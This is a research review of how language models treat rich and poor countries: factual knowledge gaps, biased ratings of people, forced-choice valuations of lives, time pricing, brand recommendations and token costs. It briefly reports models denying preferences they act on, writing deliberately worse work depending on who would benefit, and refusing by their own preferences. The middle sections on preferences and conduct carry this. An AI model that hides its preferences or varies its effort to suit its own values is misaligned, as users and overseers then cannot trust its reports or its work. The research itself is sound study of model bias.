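If a poor country emits 0.1 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person and the model answers 0.2, the relative error is 0.5. For a country that emits 15 tonnes, the same 0.1-tonne miss gives an error below 0.01. Carbon dioxide was one of the three indicators that contributed most to the gaps. Access to electricity is also easier to guess for rich countries, because the answer is nearly always 100 percent. These effects may enlarge the gap but probably do not create it, since the income groups ranked in much the same order on most of the 11 indicators.

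The evidence that alignment causes the knowledge gap is weak. Moayeri and colleagues found that chat-tuned models made smaller errors than their base versions, perhaps because base models are bad at answering questions. That average doesn't show whether poor countries gained as much as rich ones. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) addresses the question more directly, though it concerns opinions rather than statistics. When models predicted people's answers to two international surveys, preference alignment did not systematically increase equality between countries, but this doesn't show that it made inequality worse.

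### Knowing where people are poor

Giving models more knowledge of poor countries would not remove every bias against them. In *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024) gave five models the coordinates, address and surroundings of places around the world and asked for ratings from 0.0 to 9.9. GPT-4 Turbo's ratings for infant mortality had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the real figures, so the model could identify poor places fairly accurately.

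The models also rated the residents' intelligence, morality, attractiveness, likability and work ethic. Gemini Pro's intelligence ratings had a correlation of 0.67 with infant survival, so people in poorer places generally got lower scores. The five models' ratings were broadly similar, with low ratings mainly for Africa and parts of the Middle East and South Asia.

A correlation shows the order of the ratings but not how far apart they are. Manvi and colleagues therefore calculated a bias score:

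bias = correlation with infant survival × average spread of the ratings × (share of questions answered)²

Gemini Pro's bias score averaged 0.54 across the five topics, compared with 0.10 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.09 for Llama 2 70B. The gap was wider on morality, where Gemini Pro scored 0.77 and GPT-4 Turbo 0.01. A model can get a low score by rating everyone alike or by refusing to answer. These models are now old, but the range among them shows that training on web text did not make this bias unavoidable.

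### Telling true news from false

Knowing less about a country can also make a model worse at judging news from it. Coelho, Mirza and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions*, had three models rate 600 news statements, 100 from each of six regions, as true, false or unclear. Half were true and came from prominent news outlets, and half were false and came from the fact-checking service of the news agency AFP. The models rated each statement on its own, then with access to Wikipedia, and then with the article it came from. The table gives the percentage they rated correctly for the Global North and the Global South.

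| Model | Statement only (North/South) | With Wikipedia (North/South) | With the right article (North/South) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.7 / 55.3 | 42.3 / 23.3 | 99.7 / 97.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.0 / 77.7 | 63.0 / 34.0 | 99.0 / 98.3 |
| Llama 3.3 | 89.0 / 75.3 | 88.3 / 72.0 | 99.7 / 98.3 |

Coelho and colleagues counted "unclear" as a mistake. Given only the statement, GPT-4o made 210 mistakes, of which 184 were "unclear" and 26 were wrong verdicts, so its gap between North and South may come mostly from caution. Llama is better evidence of a knowledge gap, because it answered "unclear" only seven times and still did almost 14 points worse on the South.

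Letting the models search Wikipedia did not help. GPT-4o answered "unclear" for two thirds of the statements once it could search, and Claude did so for nearly half. The gap doubled for Claude, widened slightly for Llama and stayed about the same for GPT-4o. But when the models were given the right article, none had a gap larger than two points. They could evidently understand an article about Africa just as well as one about Europe, so a large part of the problem is whether a suitable article exists and whether the model finds it.

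Coelho and colleagues count the whole Asia-Pacific region as part of the *Global North*, so their figures for individual regions are clearer. Given only the statement, Claude was right 97 percent of the time for North America and 66 percent for Africa.

Another study, *News about Global North considered Truthful!* (Mandava, P and Bhadra, 2025), mainly reports a difference between real and fake news, although its title suggests that AI trusts news about rich countries more. In a collection of Indian articles, 5.1 percent of the real ones mentioned the United States, compared with 1.2 percent of the fake ones. Its explanation is that people who pay for fake news usually want to influence local opinion, so they have little reason to invent stories about distant countries.

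Mandava and colleagues then tested an older type of program that only sorts news into real and fake. When trained on news from the North, it missed 482 of 937 fake Indian articles. When trained on Indian news, it missed 847 of 937 fake articles from the North. A detector trained on one region's news thus worked badly on the other's, and in this case the fake news from the richer region was harder to catch. The experiment does not test whether a chatbot might learn to treat the mention of a rich country as a sign of truth.

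### A country's facts and a country's languages

A model's knowledge of Kenya is different from its ability to answer well in Swahili. A Kenyan official who works in English may get wrong figures about Kenya but good answers on other subjects, while someone who speaks only Swahili may get worse answers even about France. To separate the two problems, researchers have to ask models the same questions in several languages.

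In *MultiGlobeQA*, Böckling, Nosova and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions about distances, borders and other geographical relations in 17 languages, including Urdu, Vietnamese, Japanese and Chinese. When the models answered from memory, no model's accuracy differed by more than 5.7 points between its best and worst languages. This difference is small, but the researchers translated only the questions and left the instructions in English, and none of the 17 languages is native to Africa.

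Results for African languages are less even. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) compares models on seven tasks in 14 African languages, and every model did better in English on average. Gemini 2.0 sorted texts by topic about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English. Translation was much harder, because the model has to write the language as well as understand it. Google and OpenAI have since replaced Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4.1, the two strongest models in the comparison, so current models may do better.

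Language can also affect whether a model can retrieve a fact it has learned. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025) reports error rates for facts about each country in each language and describes a model that placed the Indian city of "Sourate" in Algeria. Badhe and colleagues cite research in which models did much worse in African languages with little training text, such as Amharic and Sepedi.

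Models can have trouble even with a widely spoken language if people write it in an unexpected way. Badhe and colleagues cite a study in which models did worse on messages in Indian languages written in Latin letters instead of the native script, as many people do on their phones. Some aligned models also worked less well for speakers of Nigerian and Indian English than for Americans. African languages cost more to process because models split them into more pieces, as *The African Language Tax* (2026) shows.

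These differences only partly match differences in income. Most Latin Americans can use Spanish or Portuguese, which models handle well, while many Ethiopians depend on Amharic. Improving models' Amharic would help them with any subject, but it would not add facts about Ethiopia unless the new training text contained them.

### Are the gaps closing?

*ListQA* (2026), which tests whether models can list facts drawn from Wikipedia, found that models still did worst on African and Asian content, regardless of their size or developer. They did best on South American content, followed by North American and European, so the order does not simply follow wealth. North American content makes up 78 percent of the questions, which makes the results for other continents less certain.

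In the tests by Böckling and colleagues, eight of nine recent models did better on high-income than on low-income countries when they worked from memory. The differences ranged from 0.2 points in favour of low-income countries to 5.8 points in favour of high-income ones. These gaps are smaller than those of the 2023 models, but that may not reflect progress, because the questions were so hard that there was little room for a gap. No model got more than about 25 percent right from memory, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 28.8 percent.

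Giving the models the relevant facts raised their scores but made the gap clearer, with all nine models scoring 2.3 to 9 points higher for high-income countries. In the fact-checking study, by contrast, providing the right article almost closed the gap. The results may differ because the geographical questions required calculations as well as reading, and because the facts supplied for high-income countries were typically 1.4 times as long. Eight of the nine models did best on one of the two middle-income groups, so accuracy did not rise steadily with income here either.

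Search could help poor countries more than further training does. In the test by Moayeri and colleagues, letting one model look up documents on the internet cut the difference in error between income groups from 0.15 to 0.02. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* also found that retrieved information often made predictions both more accurate and more equal between countries. But World Bank statistics are easy to find for almost every country, while a local news story may not be, which would explain why Wikipedia helped the fact-checkers so little.

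Whether a gap is closing also depends on how one measures it. Suppose accuracy rises from 60 to 95 percent on questions about rich countries and from 40 to 90 percent on questions about poor ones. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 5, but the error rate for poor countries rises from 1.5 times the rate for rich countries to twice that rate. For most purposes, the drop in errors matters more than the ratio. The ratio matters when people trust a model because it is usually right and stop checking its answers about the countries where it is wrong more often.

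The tests from 2024 and 2026 use different questions and models, so they cannot show a trend. Böckling and colleagues also tested a newer and stronger model, Claude Fable 5.1, which got 73 percent right when it had the relevant facts, but they gave it only 109 questions, too few to compare countries by income reliably. The World Bank updates its statistics every year, so researchers could ask today's leading models the 2,225 WorldBench questions, with and without search. They would need to score each statistic separately and compare the results with simple guesses, because a model could get some statistics right just by guessing zero for African countries or 100 percent for European ones.

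## Which countries do models favour when they must choose?

Some researchers have tested whom models would help if they could help only one person, by making them choose between people from different countries. Surveys of a model's opinions and tests of its knowledge do not show this. Most of the large models chose people from poorer countries, the opposite of what one would expect if training had simply taught them to favour the rich. Yet when models put a price on people's time, they usually set it lower in poorer countries.

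### How choices become exchange rates

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave models pairs of outcomes and asked which they preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question repeatedly with the outcomes in both orders and averaged the results, so a model that always picks the same letter counts as evenly split between the two outcomes.

They then gave each outcome a score, called its utility, with an average μ and a spread σ. The chance that a model picks outcome x over outcome y is

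P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. This works much like the formula behind reward models.

To compare countries, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of lives, N, and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

Each doubling of the number of lives adds the same amount of utility. The exchange rate between two countries is the ratio of lives at which their curves give equal utility. If the curves have the same slope a, one life in the second country is worth exp((b₂ − b₁) ÷ a) lives in the first.

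By this method, GPT-4o valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. It traded about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny any such preference when asked directly. Arctotherium's *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated* gives the full order, from most to least valued: Nigerians, Pakistanis, Indians, Brazilians, Chinese, Japanese, Italians, French, Germans, Britons and Americans. One Nigerian life was worth roughly 20 American lives. The order runs almost exactly from the poorest of these countries to the richest.

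A model can have such a ratio without strongly preferring one nationality. Suppose that two models each save one Nigerian rather than one American 70 percent of the time, and that every σ is 1. The first responds strongly to the number of people and saves ten rather than one of the same nationality 89 percent of the time (a = 0.75), so its exchange rate is 2.7 Americans to one Nigerian. The second responds weakly and saves the ten only 66 percent of the time (a = 0.25), so its rate is 19 to one. A high exchange rate can therefore reflect a strong preference between nationalities or a weak response to the number of people at stake.

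### How far the ranking depends on the question

This ranking disappeared when Khan and colleagues added a neutral option. But a model with no leaning would have split its forced choices evenly, and GPT-4o did not, so it seems to use nationality as a tie-breaker when it must choose.

The question's wording may also have contributed. The prompt called the two outcomes "observations about the state of the world" and asked which "implied" state the model preferred. A model could prefer news that a Nigerian has recovered from a terminal illness because it implies that good treatment is reaching Nigeria, without valuing a Nigerian life more. One critic who reworded the prompt found much weaker preferences between nationalities in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Mazeika has defended the results in an online discussion, reporting nearly identical exchange rates across several runs, but repeating a question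 cannot show whether its wording produced the answer.

GPT-4o's utilities stayed much the same when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options or put the questions after pages of software code. However, these checks compared whole lists of outcomes. A list with outcomes as different as an asteroid strike and the gift of a kayak will keep roughly the same order even if the countries within it change places.

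*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern when the choice was part of a larger task, such as writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video blog script. The study tested five models on 50 outcomes. The rankings of all 50 outcomes had an average correlation of 0.96 between tasks. For outcomes about saving or lengthening lives in seven world regions, the average was 0.88, and the correlation fell to 0.71 between the two tasks that differed most. For the typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across tasks was 2.47 times the lowest. This rate is a ratio of two utility scores, not a number of lives, so the variation does not give a margin of error for the figure of 20 Americans to one Nigerian. But it does show that a rate measured with a single prompt is not a fixed property of a model.

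Later evidence supports the general direction more than the exact rates. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the exercise with seven newer models, six of them Chinese, and lists the three highest-ranked and three lowest-ranked outcomes for each. The highest all involved saving 60 people from a poor or middle-income country in Africa or Asia, most often the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Among the lowest, which all involved saving one person, Russia and Saudi Arabia each appeared in five of the seven lists. Germany, Norway, Finland, Britain and the United States also appeared.

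Need cannot explain the whole ranking, since North Korea and Turkmenistan also scored among the lowest. The scores may partly reflect disapproval of governments, in which case people would score lower because of their government's record.

### One article and two requests

*Need or Reputation?* (AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan, 2026) tested a more ordinary decision than whose life to save. Each model played a university professor who had received two equally polite emails, one from a Global North country and one from a Global South country, and could agree to only one. The senders wanted a paywalled article, an unpublished dataset or the professor's CV. Both senders had the same academic rank: undergraduate, PhD candidate, postdoctoral researcher or tenured professor.

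The researchers paired 32 Northern countries with 80 Southern ones and listed each pair in both orders. The table's middle column is an estimate of how often a model would choose the Southern sender if both countries had the same income per head. The last column is the rank correlation between a Southern country's income and how often the model chose its senders.

| Model | Chose the Southern sender | Estimate at equal income | Correlation with income |
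|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.8% | 60% | −0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.5% | 48% | −0.69 |
| GPT-4o | 74.8% | 35% | −0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.2% | 13% | −0.22 |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 14.9% | 11% | 0.13 |

The three large models favoured senders from poorer countries, and their choices followed national income more than the North–South label. They chose senders from Ethiopia, Rwanda and Uganda almost every time, but GPT-4o chose senders from Qatar, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates in only 24 to 31 percent of their comparisons. A Southern country ten times richer than another had nine to ten times lower odds of being chosen. When a Southern country was richer than the Northern country it was paired with, as with Qatar and Greece, the large models chose the Southern sender only 38 to 44 percent of the time.

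Gemma and Llama favoured the North, and national income had little or no effect on their choices. Llama also tended to pick the sender listed first. It chose the Northern sender 95 percent of the time when that sender was listed first and 45 percent of the time when it was listed second. Singapore and Georgia were the only Southern countries whose senders Gemma chose more than half the time. It often cited Georgia's closeness to the university as a reason, apparently confusing the country with the American state.

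Google makes both Gemini and Gemma, which are at opposite ends of the table, so neither the developer nor its country can explain the difference between them. Models that favoured their makers' countries did so in disputes between states, which is a different kind of question. Gemma and Llama are much smaller than the other three models and probably had less safety training, but AlDahoul and colleagues could not separate the effects of size and safety training. The result matters in practice either way, because small models can run on a laptop or phone, where people may use them to answer private email.

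The large models also favoured the South less when both senders were established academics. When two tenured professors asked for the CV, GPT-4o and Claude chose the Southern professor only about half the time.

In a second experiment, four people of different ranks wrote from the same country. GPT-4o chose the PhD candidate in all but one of 1,568 decisions, and Gemini did so about 95 percent of the time. Claude usually chose the PhD candidate for articles and datasets, but for CVs it chose the tenured professor 73 percent of the time. Results were almost the same for Northern and Southern countries, except that Llama chose PhD candidates more often when they came from the South.

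The models mostly explained their choices by need, describing Southern researchers as lacking resources and PhD candidates as being at a vulnerable stage of their careers. But the prompt made them state their decision before the explanation, so they may have justified their choices after the fact. Choosing purely by need should also have helped undergraduates, but the five models chose them only 355 times in 8,288 decisions, and in 353 of those 355 cases the undergraduate was first on the list. The prompts mentioned the PhD candidates' dissertation research but gave no purpose for postdoctoral researchers and professors, which may have helped the PhD candidates.

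Large models and people have shown opposite biases. AlDahoul and colleagues based their scenarios on an experiment with real emails, in which academics were less likely to send a paywalled article to someone with a Nigerian or Pakistani name than to someone with a German one. If academics let a large model handle such requests, researchers from the Global South might do better than they do now, but with a small model they might do no better or even worse.

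### The price of an hour

A model can favour poorer people when giving something away and still value their time less. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) had five models act as a personal assistant to a user in each of 193 countries. The user had arrived for an appointment and was offered a payment, varied from $1 to $25, to wait another hour. The researchers estimated the amount at which the assistant switched from refusing to accepting.

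| Model | Average for Africa | Average for Europe | Variation between countries that average income explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $13.10 | $20.70 | 26% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $2.30 | $6.60 | 82% |
| GLM-5.2 | $1.10 | $6.30 | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $4.60 | $8.80 | 39% |
| Mistral Large 3 | $16.50 | $18.50 | 24% |

Every model set the highest average price for Europe. Four set the lowest for Africa, and Mistral set the lowest for South America. Across the five models, the average was $12.20 for Europe, $9.30 for North America (which here includes Central America and the Caribbean), $8.80 for Asia, $8.70 for South America and $7.50 for Africa.

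The Chinese models, DeepSeek and GLM, gave similar results across three wordings of the prompt, but the other models did not. With one wording, Mistral gave a price of $25 in all 193 countries. With another, GPT-5.4 mini gave almost the same price everywhere. The figures for those two models and for Claude reflect the averaging of three prompts more than any consistent valuation of an hour.

Africa's low prices roughly match its incomes. He and colleagues compared each country's price with the one expected from its output per person, adjusted for the cost of living. About half of African countries were above their expected price, much as in Europe. By the same standard, the models undervalued most countries in Asia and South America, where only 28 and 24 percent, respectively, were above their expected price.

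Accepting a lower price can help or harm the user, depending on whether everyone gets the same offer. If a clinic offers everyone $4 to wait an hour, an assistant that follows GLM's averages accepts for the African user, who gains $4, and refuses for the European. An African user on a low income may be glad of the money. But if the clinic can work out each assistant's limit and offer just enough, the African gets $1.10 and the European $6.30 for the same wait. Existing differences in income would then lead to unequal payments in a new transaction. The danger grows as companies and customers both use AI agents to bargain, because a company could test the customer's model in advance to find the least it will accept in each country.

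### Western values and poorer beneficiaries

GPT-4o's survey answers were close to Finnish opinion, yet its forced choices mostly favoured people from poorer countries. These results are consistent, because a model can share the opinions of people in one country and still choose to benefit people in another. A secular Finn may disagree with an Ethiopian about religion and abortion and still think the Ethiopian should get the last copy of an article.

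Trhlik and colleagues describe an earlier audit that asked GPT-4o mini millions of questions about which of two places was better in some respect, and concluded that the model systematically favoured the North. They then asked five models about 15 countries. On matters of taste, such as which country has more beautiful people or "better vibes", Claude, Mistral and Qwen leaned towards the South. Compared with their average across tasks, all five models were more favourable to the North when the question stood alone and more favourable to the South when writing a video script. Testing models with standalone questions, as is usual, may therefore make them look more pro-Northern than they are in some everyday uses.

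Poverty can also make a model rate people less favourably, even as it makes the model more likely to help them. In tests by Manvi and colleagues, models rated people in poorer places lower on intelligence and morality. A model that chooses an Ethiopian because it associates Ethiopia with need may still associate Ethiopians with lower intelligence or morality.

AlDahoul and colleagues suggest that the preference for poorer countries may come from Western-centred safety training, which would have taught the models a rich country's idea of charity. The models' explanations do use language about equity and diversity that is common in universities and aid agencies in rich countries. They also treat nationality as evidence of personal need, although a professor in Ethiopia may have a large grant while one in Greece has no access to journals. Someone who sees AI as a continuation of colonialism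 could add that a model trained in California still decides which poor people deserve help.

However, people outside rich countries also recognise a duty to help those in need. Islam, for example, requires Muslims who can afford it to give alms. The Chinese models that Zhou and Ackerman tested also ranked people from poor countries highest, but this is weak evidence of a shared norm because Chinese and American models share so much training text. AlDahoul and colleagues used only English prompts. A better test would give the same two emails to academics in Ethiopia, Qatar, China and Norway, and to models in those countries' languages. If Ethiopians and Norwegians mostly chose the same sender, it would be hard to call the models' choice Western.

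Even if the norm did come from rich countries, poorer countries would gain from it in these cases. Showing that a model learned some countries' values more than others' is therefore not enough to establish whose interests it serves. The rule disadvantages people whose need is not apparent from their country, such as a poor student in the United States or a migrant worker's child in Kuwait.

### Whether choices predict conduct

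Preferences measured in a test affect people only if models also act on them. Mazeika and colleagues found some sign that they do. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60 percent of the time. But these choices were still hypothetical, and differed from the test only in that the models weren't given a list of options.

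Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models' preferences affect real work. They had the seven models write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translate Chinese passages. Each prompt told the model that if its text won a competition, a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome, such as saving people of a given nationality. The researchers compared texts written for outcomes the model had ranked high with texts written for outcomes it had ranked low. Three other models judged the texts without being told which outcome each was written for.

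The texts written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the comparisons that had a winner, which is no better than chance. The models could write better, since texts written after a plain instruction to make a strong effort won 76.8 percent of the time. The models also wrote worse when the prize would fund something harmful. So a model that prefers saving Kenyans to saving Russians probably won't write a better essay to save Kenyans.

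This is reassuring about a model's effort, but it doesn't cover tasks where the model chooses between people. Zhou and Ackerman cite an earlier study in which models followed their stated preferences when advising on donations and when refusing requests, but those preferences had mixed or no effects on the quality of their work. Ranking scholarship applicants or recommending charities is much more like the forced-choice tests than the essay competition.

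The models favoured some countries over others only when they had to turn someone down. Before the main experiment, AlDahoul and colleagues gave each model one request at a time, and all five approved every request from every country. When asked to choose, Claude refused in 3.3 percent of cases, usually on the grounds that choosing by nationality is discriminatory.

The email prompts told the models to analyse both senders and avoid arbitrary decisions, but the only difference between the senders was their country. In practice, one sender may explain the research better or have ethical approval to use the data. AlDahoul and colleagues plan to test whether models ignore nationality when the senders differ in these ways.

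Suppose models use nationality only to choose between equally good requests, and that they favour Southern senders by Gemini's split of 87 to 13. If half of all contests were ties, Southern senders would win about 18 more in every 100 than if ties were settled by coin toss. If only two in 100 were ties, they would win less than one more. The preference would therefore matter most where requests seem equally good, as they often do when a model has only a name, a country and a short email.

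## Do the effects reach trade, income and state power?

The last step in the argument is that a model's answers affect countries' wealth and power. A little of the evidence for this shows a model changing what people do or pay. The rest is weaker, showing either how that could happen or only that wealth and AI use are correlated.

### American brands and American cities

The most direct evidence on trade concerns what chatbots tell people to buy. In *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and China's DeepSeek-V3 for advice on ten topics, using 2,070 questions that GPT-4o wrote to suit nine kinds of customer, such as people on a tight budget. They asked the questions in English, from Sweden, in March 2025, and recorded the top five recommendations in each answer. The table covers eight of the topics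 and shows how many American names each model recommended for every European or Asian one.

| Topic | American per European (Gemini / GPT-4o / DeepSeek) | American per Asian (Gemini / GPT-4o / DeepSeek) |
|---|---|---|
| Electric cars | 2.4 / 3.1 / 2.0 | 4.3 / 2.4 / 2.1 |
| Hotel chains | 5.1 / 3.2 / 3.3 | 12.7 / 11.1 / 6.4 |
| Laptops | 80 / 143 / 56 | 1.1 / 2.1 / 1.7 |
| Running shoes | 4.8 / 4.4 / 3.0 | 6.8 / 7.2 / 9.1 |
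| Smartphones | 11.7 / 18.0 / 4.1 | 0.97 / 0.70 / 0.97 |
| Telecoms providers | 21 / 3.8 / 4.8 | 36 / 140 / 23 |
| Universities | 11.7 / 8.6 / 13.2 | 42 / 143 / 140 |
| Weekend cities | 47 / 5.5 / 0.4 | 47 / 15 / 1.4 |

Rienecker and colleagues call these odds ratios, but they are ratios of counts. The largest depend on the half recommendation that the researchers added to every count to avoid dividing by zero. If a model recommends 71 American universities and no Asian ones, the ratio is 71.5 ÷ 0.5 = 143. Adding a whole recommendation instead would give 72. The researchers also write that the American models' ratios approach or exceed 7 to 1 in all comparisons, but only 17 of the 32 are above 7.

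DeepSeek favoured the United States less than both American models did in nine of the 16 comparisons. But it favoured the United States more than either of them when comparing American universities with European ones and American running shoes with Asian ones. It also recommended Tesla in 89 percent of its answers about electric cars, although the Chinese company BYD sells more of them than anyone else. A model can therefore take its government's side on Taiwan and still recommend an American company's products.

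Some of the tilt reflects the market. Europe makes few laptops, so a ratio of 143 doesn't show prejudice against European ones. The researchers compared the answers with outside rankings and found more American answers than the rankings would predict, but some of these comparisons are poor. For example, they compared the models' weekend destinations, which were nearly all American for GPT-4o and Gemini, with the cities that attract the most international visitors. Few people fly to another continent for a weekend, and it may be reasonable to assume that someone asking in English lives in the United States. The comparison for universities is stronger, because the ranking's top ten contained five European universities, four American and one Asian, while the models recommended mostly American ones.

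The audit provides little evidence about poor countries. The researchers dropped any name that appeared in fewer than 5 percent of answers on its topic, which left no African or South American names. That is unsurprising for laptops, but both continents have many universities and cities. The researchers also tested no base models, so alignment may not have contributed to the tilt.

Other studies suggest that a company's name matters most when the customer supplies little information. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) gave models lists of products with ratings, prices and reviews. Those details explained 82.4 percent of the variation in how the models ranked the products, and the brand explained 1.2 percent, mainly by deciding between closely matched products. In the audit, the models had to name the products themselves. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*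 (2026) found that models tend to name brands with more searches, news coverage and online discussion. This is a correlation, but it is consistent with the pattern coming from web text.

### From a recommendation to a sale

No study appears to have traced whether AI's favoring of some countries over others affects sales or travel bookings. The closest is *From Prompt to Purchase* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026), which combined volunteers' browsing records with their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Among people who had shown no recent interest in a brand, it compared the week after an assistant recommended that brand with earlier weeks.

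The share who searched for the brand rose from 2.9 to 7.2 percent, the share who visited its own site from 3.1 to 5.5 percent, and the share who visited a retailer's page for it from 0.8 to 1.8 percent. Rival brands that the same answer left out gained much less (0.6 points in searches). The order of the names made little difference, which suggests the audit was right to count whole lists of five.

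This is fairly good evidence that recommendations change what people look at. But nobody assigned the recommendations at random, so some users may have been about to search for the brand anyway. Iannelli and Ai work for Scrunch AI, which sells this kind of measurement. Their data come from two English-speaking markets, include no purchases and do not separate brands by country. They cite an earlier study that counted sales made through links in ChatGPT's answers and found that they were still small.

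As a rough calculation, suppose one in twenty extra visitors to a retailer's page buys a $100 pair of shoes. A thousand recommendations bring ten extra visitors and $50 in sales, so a hundred million bring $5 million. That is small compared with the more than $40 billion of goods that Nike alone sells each year. The effect could grow if AI agents start buying for people, because fewer customers would drop out between the recommendation and the purchase.

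The money spent on a brand also doesn't all go to the brand's home country. Factories in Vietnam and Indonesia make many of Nike's shoes, so a customer who switches from Adidas to Nike may change little for Vietnamese workers. Tourism is different, since a visitor who chooses Portland over Mombasa spends the money in Portland. The audit shows a plausible way for a model's preferences to affect national income through trade and travel, but nobody has yet measured how much money is involved.

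### What a request costs in different languages

Training has a more direct effect on prices. Developers who build on a model usually pay per token, and a program called a tokeniser cuts text into tokens before the model reads it. The tokeniser learns its vocabulary from sample text. Common English words usually become one token each, while a word in a language that was rare in the sample may become several.

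*The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) compared the same 2,009 sentences in English and the languages of India. With the tokeniser that OpenAI has used since GPT-4o, Hindi needed 1.57 times as many tokens as English, and Odia, the main language of Odisha state, needed five times as many. The paper also estimated the cost of a customer-service chatbot that handles 100,000 conversations a month, each of which would take 800 input tokens and 400 output tokens in English. The table converts the paper's figures to dollars, at list prices from 5 November 2026.

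| Language | GPT-5 mini | DeepSeek Flash (peak hours) | Sarvam 105B (Indian) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | $100 | $72 | $38 |
| Hindi | $157 | $202 | $50 |
| Marathi | $182 | $216 | $53 |
| Odia | $501 | $402 | $54 |

With GPT-5 mini, the English bill is $20 for 80 million input tokens at $0.25 per million, plus $80 for 40 million output tokens at $2 per million, or $100 in total. The bill in Odia is five times as high, at $500, but the difference is only 0.4 cents per conversation. The choice of model affects the price more than the choice of language does. The Indian company Sarvam charges about half as much for the chatbot in Odia as OpenAI does in English, although Arimbur and colleagues did not compare the quality of the answers.

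The extra cost depends on language, which tracks national wealth only loosely. A French business working in French pays more for the same text than a Nigerian business working in English. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) found that, on OpenAI's tokeniser, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights took 6.8 times as many tokens in Amharic as in English and 3.1 times as many in Yoruba. The ratio was 1.42 for Swahili, close to the 1.32 for French. Câmara founded a company that develops competing models.

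Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, found that Claude Fable 5.1's tokeniser used 1.45 times as many tokens for French as for English, and 1.15 times as many for Chinese. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). If it splits text into tokens the same way, a document that costs $8 to read in English would cost $11.60 in French and $9.20 in Chinese. With DeepSeek's tokeniser, Chinese needs slightly fewer tokens than English.

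Long tasks can increase the cost difference between languages. Google charges $2 per million input tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but $4 once a request exceeds 200,000 tokens. In a simulation by Serval, an AI agent reread its whole history at every step. A French user reached the higher price at step 29 and an English user at step 41. Between those steps, each French step cost 2.8 times as much as an English one.

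Free models can also put speakers of some languages at a disadvantage. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) found that Bengali needed 1.56 times as many tokens as English on GPT-4o, but about 4.5 times as many on two open-weight models. A school that runs one of those models on its own computer pays no fee per token, but it needs more memory and waits longer for Bengali than for English.

Serval also tested the cause by training tokenisers that differed only in how much French their training text contained. The tokeniser trained on no French used about 1.82 times as many tokens for French as for English. When French made up a quarter of the text, the ratio fell to 1.17. Skewed data therefore raises the price of using a model. But developers build the tokeniser before pre-training starts, so even perfectly representative preference data from annotators would not change the prices in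 the table.

### Who uses AI

People in richer countries use AI more, and the gap is growing. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) reports that 24.7 percent of working-age people in the Global North and 14.1 percent in the Global South used generative AI in the second half of 2025. By early 2026, the shares were 27.5 and 15.4 percent, according to the company's *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026). The gap therefore grew from 10.6 to 12.1 percentage points, though the ratio of North to South hardly changed (1.75 to 1.79). An earlier edition, *AI Diffusion Report*, found that the gap widens sharply where output per person is below $20,000 a year, and that fewer than 10 percent of people use AI in some of the poorest countries.

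Microsoft estimates these figures from data about its own products, adjusting for each country's devices, internet access and population, according to the Korean news site Digital Today. The figures are probably less certain in countries where most people go online by phone.

A country can also lead in building AI models without leading in their use. The United States ranked 21st in AI use in early 2026, at 31.3 percent, while the United Arab Emirates, which UNCTAD's definition places in the Global South, ranked first at 70.1 percent.

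The correlation in the figures by income has obvious explanations other than training. Microsoft estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI, such as electricity and an internet connection. A less biased model would not help them until they had these.

Language differences are the best sign that training contributes to gaps in AI use between countries. Countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little training text, use AI less even after Microsoft adjusts for income and internet access. Microsoft also attributes some of the recent growth in AI use in Asia to models' improved command of Asian languages, with the largest gains in South Korea, Thailand and Japan. Neither finding is proof, because Malawi also differs from richer countries in schooling and in how many people work at a desk, and Microsoft sells the products whose improvement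 it credits. The data also don't show whether people who use AI earn more as a result.

### Countries without leverage

Effects on state power are harder to measure than effects on sales. Tests have found that models' answers about Taiwan and Xinjiang can favor one side or another, but nobody appears to have traced a diplomatic decision to a model's answer. A more developed argument concerns what a government can do when a foreign model harms its citizens.

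*Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) argues that a country has little leverage over a developer if it accounts for a small share of sales and has none of the developer's computers or technical documents on its territory. The documentation, the training and the people affected may be in three different countries, so each company involved can say another is responsible. Threatening to shut a company out is also less effective for a small market than for a large one, because the small market would mostly deprive itself of the company's products.

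By one count, fewer than 20 audits and assessments of AI systems across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia were published in ten years. Researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone. Most of the audited systems are not language models, so the evidence supports the argument about chatbots only by analogy.

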